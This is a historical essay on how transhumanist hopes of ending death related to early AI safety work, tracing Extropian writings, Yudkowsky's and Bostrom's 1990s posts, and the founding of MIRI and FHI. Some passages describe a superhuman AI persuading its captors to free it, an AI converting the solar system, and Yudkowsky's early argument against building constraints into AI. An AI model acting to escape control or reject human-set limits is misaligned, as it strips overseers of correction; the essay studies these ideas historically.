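# How life-extension and anti-death commitments shaped early AI safety priorities

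## The people, the groups and the question of influence

The first organisations to work on the danger of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) grew out of a small movement whose members also hoped to end ageing and death. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) places both men among the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, in the 1990s. Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, including the limit on lifespan. Whether that belief shaped the early work on AI and whether it distorted that work are separate questions.

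### From cryonics to the Extropians

The biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but he meant something gentler by it than the later movement did. Farman (2022) notes in *Transhumanism* that Huxley looked forward in his essay to "techniques of spiritual development" and left out the space travel and reproductive technology he wrote about elsewhere.

The plan to beat death by engineering owes much to Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher who began thinking about death and science in hospital beds after being wounded in the Second World War. He self-published *The Prospect of Immortality* in 1962, and a commercial publisher took it up two years later. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) sets out the reasoning behind his proposal, now called cryonics. Chemical activity stops at a low enough temperature, and medicine keeps improving. So one could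 freeze a person whom today's doctors cannot save, and later doctors could repair both the freezing damage and whatever killed the patient. In the opening of his book, which the blogger bheater quotes in *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?*, Ettinger qualified the medical part with the words "If civilization endures". Frozen patients depend on that condition but cannot affect it, so anyone who signs up has a personal stake in civilisation lasting another century or several. It is unclear whether anyone in the 1960s drew that conclusion.

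The jacket of the 1965 British edition of Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality* offered readers the chance to "live for ever, here on this earth". Few took up the offer. The historian Jill Lepore recounts in *The Iceman* that the first freezing, in 1966, went badly and the body was buried a few months later. She adds that laboratory scientists generally don't expect the dead to be revived. bheater reports that only one of the bodies stored before 1974 is still frozen; the others thawed after the companies storing them failed.

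Cryonics did bring people together. Farman calls it transhumanism's "catchment site", which drew in space enthusiasts, biologists, physicists, science-fiction writers and computer scientists. The computer scientists were important to what came later. Ettinger had already listed robots with dolphins and extraterrestrials as the three likely kinds of non-human intelligence, and had written that a personality might carry on in a machine.

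Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-born writer who renamed himself FM-2030, gave the scene some of its vocabulary. He taught future studies in New York in the 1960s and led a group of optimists called the UpWingers. His book *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) described the "transhuman" as a transitional human, recognisable by signs such as prostheses, test-tube conception and constant travel. Bostrom remarks that nobody explained why cosmetic surgery and frequent flying would bring a person closer to posthumanity. Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, cryopreserved FM-2030 after his death in 2000.

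In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler argued for machines that build things molecule by molecule. In Bostrom's summary, a mature version of this technology could abolish most disease and ageing and revive cryonics patients, but it could also produce vast arsenals very quickly. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute the same year to prepare the world for the technology and work towards its safe use. Yudkowsky and Bostrom later took a similar position on AI, arguing that work on safety should start early because the same technology could cure death or enable mass killing.

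Through the 1970s and 1980s the clubs for life extension, cryonics and space colonies had little contact with one another. Max More did much to bring them into contact. Born Max O'Connor in Bristol, he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor while a student at Oxford, according to *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story in the British newspaper *The Observer*. In 1988 More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine ("extropy" was their term for the opposite of entropy), and in 1992 they founded Extropy Institute. The institute had a written creed, the Extropian Principles, and held conferences, but Bostrom thinks its mailing list perhaps mattered most.

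McClellan counted only about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the list, and noted that many had arrived by way of cryonics. More told him that his own teenage enthusiasms, from libertarianism to life extension, all had to do with escaping limits: "freedom from gravity, freedom from death". The mood was optimistic, and McClellan's article never mentions AI as a danger to humanity. It does mention pollution, which More cared about because Extropians planned to live a long time and would need the planet themselves: "It's not our children and grandchildren we're worried about. It's ourselves."

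One member told McClellan about the several bodies he would like to have after "uploading", which means moving a human mind onto a computer. In the usual account, one would scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons, combine that with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run it all as software. The software would have the original person's memories and personality, but no body to grow old. Transhumanists disagree about whether it would be the same person.

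### The singularity, Friendly AI and the institutes

In March 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tied these hopes to machine intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, from networks that "wake up", from close links between people and machines, or from biology. He expected it to drive further progress on ever shorter timescales, including the creation of still greater intelligence. He called its arrival the singularity, the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

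Vinge's short paper presents extinction and immortality as the bad and good outcomes of a single event. He thought physical extinction was possible and perhaps not the worst outcome, since human-like minds might survive as components inside larger systems. He also thought it hopeless to lock a superhuman machine away. If your captors thought a million times more slowly than you, he argued, then over some years of your own time you would surely find "helpful advice" to give them that happened to set you free. But if everything went as well as anyone could ask, immortality "would be achievable".

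Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. They wanted a version of the movement that academics could respect and that was open to all political views. The association had about 3,000 members by 2005. Farman writes that it arose from the dissolution of Extropy Institute, but Bostrom, writing in 2005, refers to the institute's current president, so the two organizations must have overlapped.

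Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000 (Timelines, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). Its stated purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so it began as a project to build such an AI and to build it well. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly" as a technical term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them once it can make plans in the real world, and that stays that way however far it improves beyond the human level. This definition excluded solutions that worked only while the AI was unintelligent or deceived.

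When asked what Friendly behaviour would amount to, Yudkowsky usually gave a quick summary that included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". Death was thus present at the founding as one item among four, though he added that the phrase was meant for human listeners and not for the machine. Those listeners included the Extropians list, where Yudkowsky (2001) had posted a draft for comment earlier that year, circulating it "in the community first". A later summary by the Singularity Institute described the hoped-for benefits more mildly, saying that an AI smarter than humans could help to eradicate diseases, avert nuclear risks and make lives richer. The difference could reflect a change of mind or just a change of audience. The institute took its present name, MIRI, in January 2013, and it now wants AI development to stop altogether until someone has solved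 the alignment problem, which is how to give such a system aims that are safe for people.

The Future of Humanity Institute turned to AI more slowly. Sandberg (2024), one of its first researchers and a fellow Extropian, acknowledges in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that his history is not unbiased. The institute first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, starting with an EU-funded project on improving cognition. By about 2010 its members had concluded that enhancement would matter little in the coming years compared with global catastrophes and AI. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014). The move away from enhancement is a little hard to explain if the institute chose its topics directly out of a wish for longer lives. But its members may have come to see AI as a faster way to achieve them, and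 a list of research topics can't show whether they did.

LessWrong, a website for discussing rationality, was the last of these groups to appear, in February 2009. Yudkowsky started it with his own posts from *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog written mostly by him and the economist Robin Hanson, another regular of the Extropian years. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* records that some of the first users came from SL4, Yudkowsky's earlier transhumanist mailing list. Timelines notes that the Singularity Institute soon called the site "a key venue" for its recruitment.

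### The argument that death is an evil

The belief at issue, the anti-death commitment, is that involuntary death, including death from old age, is a great evil that technology should end. Put as an argument, it goes like this:

- Death harms the person who dies, because it takes away good life that he or she would otherwise have had.
- The fact that ageing is natural, and comes to everyone, does not excuse the harm or make it smaller.
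- Technology may be able to end it.

If all of that is right, people have a strong reason to try.

Philosophers call the opening premise the deprivation account. Epicurus argued against it long ago that a dead person no longer exists and so cannot suffer a loss. The usual reply compares whole lives. A woman who dies at thirty has had less than she would have had by living to eighty, and this is bad for her even though she never feels the loss. Most people accept this reasoning about a death at thirty, and the anti-death commitment extends it to deaths at eighty and at eight hundred.

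One can resist the extension by doubting, as Vinge did, that a mind of fixed capacity could live forever. Within some thousands of years, he thought, it would run out of new things to think and resemble "a repeating tape loop". A mind that kept growing would avoid this, but might end up with little fellow-feeling for the person it started as. These doubts concern how much good life remains to lose, and do not show that losing it is harmless. They also explain why the word "involuntary" matters. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet, whom Bostrom counts as an ancestor of the movement, imagined a lifespan with no fixed limit that would end when a person "finds life a burden".

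Death being natural doesn't make it good, since smallpox was natural too. Defending cryonics in a similar way, More told McClellan that his philosophy teacher had thought it ghastly but admitted he had no rational argument against it. An opponent must identify a benefit of death, often said to be turnover in power and ideas, and show that it outweighs the loss. The claim about technology is an empirical prediction, and in 1962 it seemed unlikely to prove true.

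The argument does not mention AI. It applies to AI only if superintelligence is the fastest or most likely way to end ageing, and even then the practical implications are unclear. People who focus on how many die each day will want superintelligence soon, while those who hope to live for a thousand years have more to lose than most if it goes wrong, and may want it developed later and safely.

### Three kinds of influence, and bias

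The claim that the anti-death commitment "shaped" early AI safety could mean several things. One is that it shaped the founders' goals, so that they wanted superintelligence partly to end death and would otherwise have described a good outcome differently. Yudkowsky's summary shows that death was on his list, but not that the list would have led him to different conclusions without it.

The claim could instead be about what counted as a catastrophe. Everyone could survive the coming century while humanity permanently lost the chance to become posthuman, with lifespans or abilities far beyond our own. Someone who had set their heart on that future may call this a disaster, while someone content with seventy or eighty decent years may see little wrong with it.

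A third possibility is that the first AI safety groups drew their members, readers and donors from cryonics and life-extension circles. This could be true even if nobody's reasoning about AI depended on a premise about death.

None of these three claims establishes bias. A person is biased, in the sense that matters here, if they hold a conclusion more firmly than their own stated reasons support, or rank outcomes in a way those reasons don't support. Suppose a forecaster's only evidence is a hardware trend that supports even odds of superhuman AI by 2030, yet he says it is nearly certain. A wish to be alive for the event might explain his overconfidence. Or suppose a woman thinks that rushing AI carries a one-in-ten risk of killing everyone, but would rush anyway because ageing will otherwise kill her and everyone she knows. If she cares only about people now alive, her ranking may follow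 from her reasons, and objecting to her values is an argument about ethics, not bias. If she instead says that the countless people of the future matter just as much as the living, her ranking no longer follows, and it is fair to ask what else is influencing it.

The test has some limitations. A biased forecast can turn out to be right. The bias can also run towards pessimism, since people who expect to live for centuries might exaggerate threats to their lives. And the test works cleanly only where people wrote down both their probabilities and their values, which most of them usually did not do.

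### Why membership is not enough

Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky, Drexler and Hanson all moved in Extropian circles, and most of them later worked on the risks of AI. This overlap doesn't establish that their shared beliefs led them to that work.

Interest in cryonics and interest in AI may have a common source. In Farman's account, transhumanists hold that the mind is fundamentally information. Anyone who believes this has reason to think that a frozen or copied brain might preserve a person, and that a computer might come to have a mind. The same people would then be interested in both, even if neither interest had led to the other.

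The list was also one of the few places to discuss superintelligence. Bostrom writes that the transhumanist email lists, at their best, were far ahead of printed books and journals on the implications of future technology, and that they attracted people who were "not necessarily joiners". Someone who was resigned to dying at eighty but curious about superintelligence might well have been on the list in 1995.

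The members also disagreed about AI, with some transhumanists thinking the singularity likely and others expecting no sudden change. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this publicly for weeks in 2008. Yudkowsky's own view had changed too, and Ough writes that his excitement about AI "had turned to terror". If his view of death stayed the same, it cannot by itself explain that change, though it may have made the outcome of AI matter more to him both before and after.

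The worry about AI is also older than the Extropians. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make, because it could design better machines than they could. He added a proviso, which Vinge quotes, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and he relied on no premise about ageing for either point.

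Showing influence takes more than overlap. The most direct evidence is a text in which a founder reasons from the badness of death to a conclusion about AI, although people write for an audience and leave things out. Definitions and formal models are harder to distort, because a reader can change the weight given to present lives or to a posthuman future and see whether the answer changes. Records of money, conferences and recruits help establish who joined, but they are little help in explaining why those people believed what they did. Surveys can show how common the commitment was, and dated forecasts can be used to check whether people with more to gain from an early singularity in fact predicted one. The most informative comparison is between people who worried about AI but did not hope to end death and people who hoped to end death but did not worry about AI. Historians and critics have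 already read much of this material and disagree about it, partly because some are discussing influence and others bias.

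## What the founders wrote about death and AI

Max More, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all posted to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, and they also published essays online or in journals. If hatred of death drove the early work on AI, some of these writings should argue from one to the other. Some do, but fewer than one might expect, and Yudkowsky's most personal statement on the subject from that decade, a post of September 1998, goes against that argument.

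### The Extropian Principles

In July 1996, just after the list moved to a new server, More (1996) posted *The Extropian Principles* for newer subscribers who might not have read them. The first of the group's five principles, "Boundless Expansion", opens with the pursuit of "more intelligence, wisdom, and effectiveness, an unlimited lifespan". More calls it absurd to meekly accept "natural" limits on the lifespan. He supports research on ageing, with biostasis (suspending the body's processes, as cryonics tries to do) as an interim measure and uploading as a long-term possibility.

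AI has a much smaller part in the document, where More lists it among many technologies that will speed up the transformation of human life. He expects people to merge with their machines eventually, and he mentions the singularity only as something that "some of us" see coming. He doesn't single out AI as the way to end death or treat it as a danger.

Two of More's claims could have led him to worry about AI. He thought that longer lives would make people wiser and less reckless, and he favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies". Together, these suggest that people who hope to live for centuries should take special care with a technology that might kill them. More didn't draw this conclusion, and the document's tone discourages it. He wants Extropians to dismiss gloom, writes that new technology "excites rather than frightens us", and complains about environmentalists'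 "irresponsible doomsday predictions". Anyone on the list who wanted to warn about AI would have had to argue against this optimism.

The Extropian creed is limited evidence of what individual Extropians believed. Max More himself wrote that they held its attitudes "in common to various degrees", and subscribers who only read the mailing list left no record of what they thought about living forever.

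### "As fast as possible"

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he announced the essay *Staring into the Singularity* to the list on 18 November 1996. He recommended it to "all humans on the planet Earth" and summed up its practical advice, which he called the Interim Meaning of Life, as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996).

Yudkowsky explained his hurry in a later version of the essay, revised by 2001, where he wrote that he had had it with "a planetary death rate of 150,000 sentient beings per day". He listed old age alongside torture chambers, disease and world hunger. On this reasoning, each day of delay means another 150,000 deaths, or about 55 million a year. The simple story depends on this argument, that superintelligence should be built quickly because death is an evil and superintelligence would end it.

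The death toll doesn't appear in the 1996 announcement, though. In it, Yudkowsky stressed that beings smarter than humans would be utterly incomprehensible and that discussing life after the singularity was futile. That view is hard to reconcile with promising people immortality.

On 3 December 1996, in a thread called "Singularity-worship", Yudkowsky gave a quite different reason for wanting the singularity. He argued that people do most things for the sake of something else. Someone might cross the room to get a tissue, which they want so that they can blow their nose and stop an itch. If you follow such a chain far enough, you usually reach a goal that evolution or upbringing put there without justification. A mind that questioned all its goals would look for one that justified itself. Yudkowsky called such a goal the Meaning of Life, and he thought it would be the same for every observer.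 He hadn't managed to find it, so he proposed to get to the singularity and let something smarter find it.

He concluded that the "Powers", Vinge's word for superhuman minds, would be ethical. Once they had worked out what was truly worth doing, that knowledge would override whatever goals their builders had given them. He therefore thought programmers should not install anything like the Laws of Robotics, since such rules might interfere and backfire "in a major, major way".

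Under this argument, the Powers decide whether humans survive. Yudkowsky argued that if our lives have objective meaning, the Powers will know it and leave us alone. If our lives have none, he wrote, then ethically speaking he didn't "care if we get ground up for spare atoms". He believed that human lives had meaning, and he assured the list that the Powers wouldn't kill anyone. But his argument left open whether death is an evil at all, which was one of the things he wanted a superintelligence to find out.

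### "Singularity, Breaker of Dreams"

Twenty-one months later, Yudkowsky was less sure that anyone would survive. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) begins with his childhood hopes. As a boy he owned *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a journalist's book about cryonics, space colonies and similar projects, which was also on More's reading list. He wanted to upload himself, walk through his favourite fictional worlds, build his own planet and explore the galaxy "with effective immortality". Then he borrowed a book by Vinge from the library, read a sentence about the singularity on page 47, and knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life.

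Yudkowsky's anti-death commitment came before his interest in AI, at least as he told it at eighteen. That gives some support to the simple story, but he told it in order to criticise it. He had noticed that his picture of the singularity was "suspiciously malleable to my own desires". He had been sure that the Powers would be ethical, and had taken this to mean that he would live and become one of them. He no longer thought this followed, since perfectly ethical Powers might still take humanity apart for its atoms because it was efficient.

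He was prepared to accept this. He wrote that the only reward for his work might be a painful death for himself, the people he loved and everyone else. "So we'll die?" he wrote. "All the other generations have died." He did not consider his own death a special tragedy. He asked, "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater", and added that humanity was certain to die out within a billion years anyway.

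This is hard to reconcile with the anti-death commitment. He was consoling himself with the thought that death comes to everybody, and the commitment's defenders reject that consolation.

He added that his dedication to the singularity was "fairly unaffected" by the probabilities of these outcomes, which he let vary between 0% and 90%. That seems strange to say about the chance of everyone dying. He had two arguments for this position, and he treated survival very differently in each.

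One of them appears in another piece from the same year. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, considered the possibility that all goals have zero value, and decided not to worry about it because it "cancels out of distribution-of-effort calculations". The idea is easy to write down. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, and let *V(a)* be the value of taking some action *a* if it does. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. The expected value of the action is then

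*p* × *V(a)* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *V(a)*

Changing *p*, the probability that life is meaningful, multiplies the value of every action by the same factor, so it never changes which action is best. Human extinction in a meaningless universe counts as zero in this calculation. A person who thinks *p* is 10% should therefore do the same things as a person who thinks it is 99%. Yudkowsky thought humans were not clever enough to discover what the meaning was, so the best action was to build something that could.

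The other argument came out the next day, when a list member who signed himself den Otter objected that they couldn't rely on Yudkowsky's remark that people might survive after all. Yudkowsky replied that the world was unstable and that the only real choice was between a singularity and death in a nuclear war or a "nanowar", a war fought with the molecular machines that Drexler had described. If he was right, and the singularity had a 90% chance of killing everyone, somebody who cared only about staying alive would also go ahead, because going ahead would give people one chance in ten of living and holding back would give them none.

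He made both arguments within two days, and either would have been enough for his conclusion. The post therefore shows only that his case for haste, as he stated it there, didn't need the premise that death is an evil, not that he was indifferent to survival.

Yudkowsky was plainly on guard against wishful thinking, and he praised philosophies that contradict the people who hold them, but his reasoning may still have been biased. In 1996 he wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible because the Powers would be ethical and would spare us, and in 1998 he wanted to reach it just as fast although they might not. Since his conclusion stayed the same when his reasons changed, he may have had some other motive for it. Attachment to the project itself would fit better than a fear of death, because he had just talked himself out of expecting to live. But this is guesswork about motives, and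 Yudkowsky's signature at the time included a disclaimer that he wasn't telling readers everything he thought he knew.

### Objections from people who wanted to survive

Den Otter wanted transhumanists to reach superintelligence first, by gradually uploading and augmenting humans rather than through AI. Yudkowsky thought this was far too slow. He estimated that each round of neurological enhancement would take at least a decade and would have to start in infancy to work really well. He also wrote that he trusted humans "even less than I trust AIs". He thought that trying to control the singularity could leave the Earth a bare wasteland before a superintelligence emerged anyway. "While I might find this outcome acceptable, I don't think anyone else would", he wrote.

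There is evidence that he was right about this. In March 1999, in the thread *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a list member told Yudkowsky that the only acceptable singularity was "the kind where you personally transcend", and that they would rather have no singularity than live at the mercy of posthuman gods. They compared superintelligence with nanotechnology and war as "God vs monkeys with fancy toys", and thought Yudkowsky was wrong to worry more about the latter, which they saw as dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people.

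In this exchange, the wish to live led quite directly to a worry about AI. The member who insisted on surviving was afraid of superintelligence, while Yudkowsky, who claimed not to insist on it, wanted to press on. One exchange can't establish how common this pattern was, but it is evidence against the idea that the anti-death commitment pushed people only towards haste.

Bostrom raised a more careful version of the objection in December 1998. Yudkowsky's argument depended on our not knowing what is good. Bostrom replied that we surely know some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, so we can't assume that causing a singularity is right no matter what. For example, he suggested, it may be morally better if people now alive get the chance to survive into the world after the singularity. If so, their survival should affect "when and how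 hard" to push for it.

This is the clearest sentence from the 1990s in which a founder of AI safety connects the survival of living people to the timing of AI. But it leaves open whether their survival is a reason to hurry or to delay. Bostrom also put the point as a conditional and didn't say how much weight it should get.

Yudkowsky answered "Not at all!" He argued that if saving the living really was moral, superintelligent beings would see this for themselves and do it. If they turned out not to be bound by morality, that would be "a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except to try.

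Bostrom didn't think that trying was good enough. In a further post on 7 December, Bostrom (1998) agreed that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by words like "good" and "right", but he doubted that this would make it care. Some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he saw no reason why this should stop being possible above some level of intelligence. He wanted to build values in, with safeguards such as a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule the AI's other laws by democratic decision. Anyone who accepts his claim about the psychology of artificial minds has a reason to work on AI safety, whether or not anyone hopes to extend human life.

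### A deadline and a farewell

Yudkowsky's next large document, *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), proposed reaching the Singularity by building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less clever than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself. He wanted it built by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought it would probably have to be finished by then to arrive before more destructive technologies, chiefly nanotechnology.

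*The Plan to Singularity* describes a race to reach the singularity before molecular weapons could wipe out humanity. A year saved would have been worth much less with no rival technology close behind. If the death toll from ageing had been behind the schedule, one would expect Yudkowsky to count each year of delay as a loss in itself. Even extinction counts as failure in the plan partly because it would prevent the singularity. Yudkowsky defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System, "thus permanently preventing the Singularity". He added that most of his readers would want to share the singularity with as many people as possible, so billions of deaths would probably amount to "at least a partial failure".

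That wording is chilly, but an message Yudkowsky (2000) sent to the list on 9 May 2000, eleven weeks before the founding of the Singularity Institute, suggests that he did mind who died. It was about the death of Sasha Chislenko, a fellow transhumanist whose writings he had read but whom he had never met. Yudkowsky wrote that "His death was not necessary", hoped that it would remind everyone of "what we fight for", and ended the first part of the message with "May it be among the last."

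In September 1998 he had written that all the other generations had died, as if that made death bearable. In these lines he finds a single death unbearable and describes the common cause as a fight to stop such deaths. He may have changed his mind in the twenty months between. I suspect most readers will think it more likely that he held both attitudes and expressed whichever suited the occasion, bravado in a philosophical post and grief in a farewell.

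The texts don't show which attitude was closer to his private motive, or whether he would have wanted superintelligence so badly if he had been content with an ordinary lifespan. The argument about a race against nanotechnology doesn't depend on any premise about ageing, but someone with no interest in living forever might never have looked for it.

### From speed to safety

In a series of blog posts in 2008, Yudkowsky described how he had changed his mind, referring to his younger selves by year as if they were different people. In 2000 he decided that AI safety was a problem, and in late 2002 he decided that it was a reason to stop.

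Yudkowsky's doubt in 2000 began with his argument that the possibility of a meaningless universe cancels out of any decision. He recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that by then he thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was, so nobody could have a legitimate quarrel with the project. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. He could reply that if nothing is right, it isn't right to respect people's preferences either. But people with this preference would still have a motive to support some other project, so there would be a quarrel after all.

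Yudkowsky also thought about Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute and "would probably prefer not to die, even if life were meaningless". Yudkowsky believed that someone who helps you out of altruism should really be doing what they think they are doing, and he didn't want to take Atkins's money on false pretences. So he started to work out what morality one might give an AI in case it couldn't discover one itself.

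This amounts to correcting the earlier sum. Where he had written zero for the case in which life has no meaning, he now needed a term for what people want. Call it *H(a)*, the extent to which an action gives people what they want, including staying alive. The expected value becomes

*p* × *V(a)* + (1 − *p*) × *H(a)*

and *p* no longer drops out. If *H* is very low for an AI that kills everyone, a plan that looked best before may not be best now.

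From the start, Yudkowsky's reasons for working on Friendly AI included concern for the survival of living people. But this concern isn't the anti-death commitment, because almost everybody would prefer that a machine not kill them, including people who are resigned to dying at eighty. Yudkowsky doesn't mention ageing in this account. He says he was moved by honesty towards a donor and a perfectionist's dislike of a hole in his theory. He also insists that his reasons "don't matter at all", because what made the difference was that he began to work on the problem in detail.

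These recollections call for some care. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky warns that memory is fallible and that he doesn't trust his own reconstruction, and he asks readers not to make him go back to his old writings because "that's too much pain". Where his account can be checked, it is fairly accurate. He remembers the argument about meaninglessness much as he put it in 1998. He also remembers not wanting to slow down "with so many lives at stake" and with nanoweapons on the way, which matches the death toll in his essay and the deadline in his plan. But his account of the doubt of 2000 leaves out Bostrom, who had urged him two years earlier to take the survival of living people into account.

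*Creating Friendly AI* followed in 2001. Yudkowsky had told the list in 1996 that the Powers would be ethical, but he now treated it as an open question whether an AI would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". For a while, he believed both that AI needed careful design and that he should build it soon. He was still updating *The Plan to Singularity* in April 2001, and he marked much of it as obsolete, partly because he now thought a small private team might build the seed AI with fewer resources than he had expected.

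The second step came in late 2002, when Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would have done if anyone had built them. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls this the moment he understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He writes that he had always worn a seat belt and knew he could die as an individual, but he had thought the future was indestructible, and he had learned to treasure it as something "far more important than my own life". Even after he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he still believed that if people survived, the singularity would happen and turn out well.

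His reasons for stopping were that he had come to think only a small fraction of possible AI designs would be safe, and that someone who doesn't know the rules can't tell how much harm that ignorance will do. He also reasoned that good arguments for taking a risk don't reduce it, and that being the best available project doesn't help if the best isn't good enough. He concluded that his younger self should have said, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." In a comment under the post, he explained that knowing this would require a precise definition of Friendliness and a mathematical proof that the AI has this property when it starts, assuming that the computer chip works as it should.

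Yudkowsky imagines a programmer saying "Oops", followed by the thud of six billion falling bodies. He had been willing to contemplate those deaths in 1998, but by 2002 he had changed his view of how likely they were and no longer trusted a superintelligence to make them worthwhile. He also gives a less flattering reason for taking so long to change his mind. In his field, admitting that you weren't ready to write code lowered your status, and he thinks this held him back more than his eagerness for the singularity did.

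The change affected which research Yudkowsky supported. In December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see research organisations pursue human intelligence enhancement, which he had dismissed as too slow when den Otter suggested it, though he doubted that anyone would pay for it. Other people were now making the case for speed to him. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, commented under the 2008 post that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so if Yudkowsky insisted on solving it first, somebody else would build the AI before him and his work would make no difference. Legg's objection was about rivals and did not rely on the number of people dying each day. By 2025 Yudkowsky was also answering the argument that those deaths justify speed. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to his book with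 Nate Soares, he replied that a rushed superintelligence would kill the same people it was supposed to save.

### The dragon

Bostrom argued against delay more forcefully than Yudkowsky ever had, but he was writing about medicine. In his "Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", which the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published in 2005, a dragon demands thousands of people to eat every day. Nobody can hurt it, so the kingdom adapts. Officials organise railways to deliver the victims on time, and learned people explain that being eaten by the dragon is part of being human. Eventually engineers work out how to build a missile that could pierce the dragon's scales. The king hesitates, then pays for it. After years of work the missile kills the dragon, and the survivors ask why they didn't start sooner.

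The dragon in Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" represents ageing. Bostrom states the moral at the end: people who can't escape an evil learn to make excuses for it, and they keep making them after escape becomes possible. The excuses then delay a cure, and people die each day of the delay. He calculates that curing ageing in 25 years instead of 24 would mean more deaths than there are people in Canada. He adds that the goal is more years of healthy life, not extra years of frailty.

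That argument works only if hurrying doesn't make things much worse. This is a reasonable assumption about most research on ageing. A failed drug may harm the patients who take it, but it won't end civilisation, and researchers can try again. In the story, the king has no reason to fear that his missile will destroy the kingdom. If the missile were a superintelligence, the calculation would have to include the chance that it kills everybody, and an extra year spent on safety could then save far more people than would die because of the delay.

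Bostrom had already listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the dangers in his 2002 paper on existential risk. He urged speed about ageing and caution about extinction in the same few years, but these conflict only if the cure for ageing has to come from AI, and the fable never mentions AI. The fable is good evidence that Bostrom had a strong anti-death commitment, but poor evidence that he reasoned from it to his views on superintelligence. At the end of the story, the king tells his people that they now have time to get things right and to learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky had given up his plans three years earlier because he no longer believed that the builders of a superintelligence would have that chance.

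## What was counted as a catastrophe

Bostrom gave the early AI safety groups their standard term for what they were trying to prevent, "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (2002) defined it as a risk that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be a catastrophe, but people disagree much more about what humanity's potential is, so the second half of the definition and his examples of it are better evidence of what Bostrom valued.

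His first audience largely shared those values, and few of them would have asked him why a posthuman future was desirable. He presented an early version at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001, thanked Robin Hanson and Brian Atkins for their comments, and published the paper in a journal that had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes, with names partly borrowed from T. S. Eliot. In one class, "bangs", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. He listed the possible causes roughly from most to least probable, starting with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, just above engineered viruses and well above asteroids. He suggested that someone might ask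 it to solve a mathematical problem and it might turn the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. One can fear this without wanting to live longer. Bostrom thought this class took for granted the value judgement that being alive is no worse than not existing.

His definitions of the other classes all refer to posthumanity, which he describes in a footnote as a society of technologically enhanced beings with "much greater intellectual and physical capacities, much longer life-spans, etc."

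In a shriek, people become posthuman but attain only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". For example, the first person to upload might use the extra speed to become smarter, repeat this until nobody could resist them, and then stop anyone else from following. An intolerant world government or a superintelligence with faulty goals could have a similar effect.

In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things we value. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so any that spent resources on "hobbies" (activities with no economic use) might lose out to those that didn't. Play, and perhaps even consciousness, could disappear this way without anyone intending it.

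In a crunch, humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman, "although human life continues in some form". Bostrom suggests that civilisation might collapse after using up the coal and oil it would need to recover, or that a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might take over the world and use surveillance to stay in power. He compares the second case to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where most people are content and stay youthful until they die at about sixty. Bostrom includes such a regime because it might keep humanity below "a posthuman level" for good, whereas readers usually dislike the novel's world because its rulers have conditioned people to be content.

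Bostrom's definition of existential disaster includes "technological arrest", in which the step to posthumanity proves too difficult. This example involves no collapse or tyranny. People might live to eighty-five in peace and comfort, bring up children, and write novels for as long as the Earth stayed habitable.

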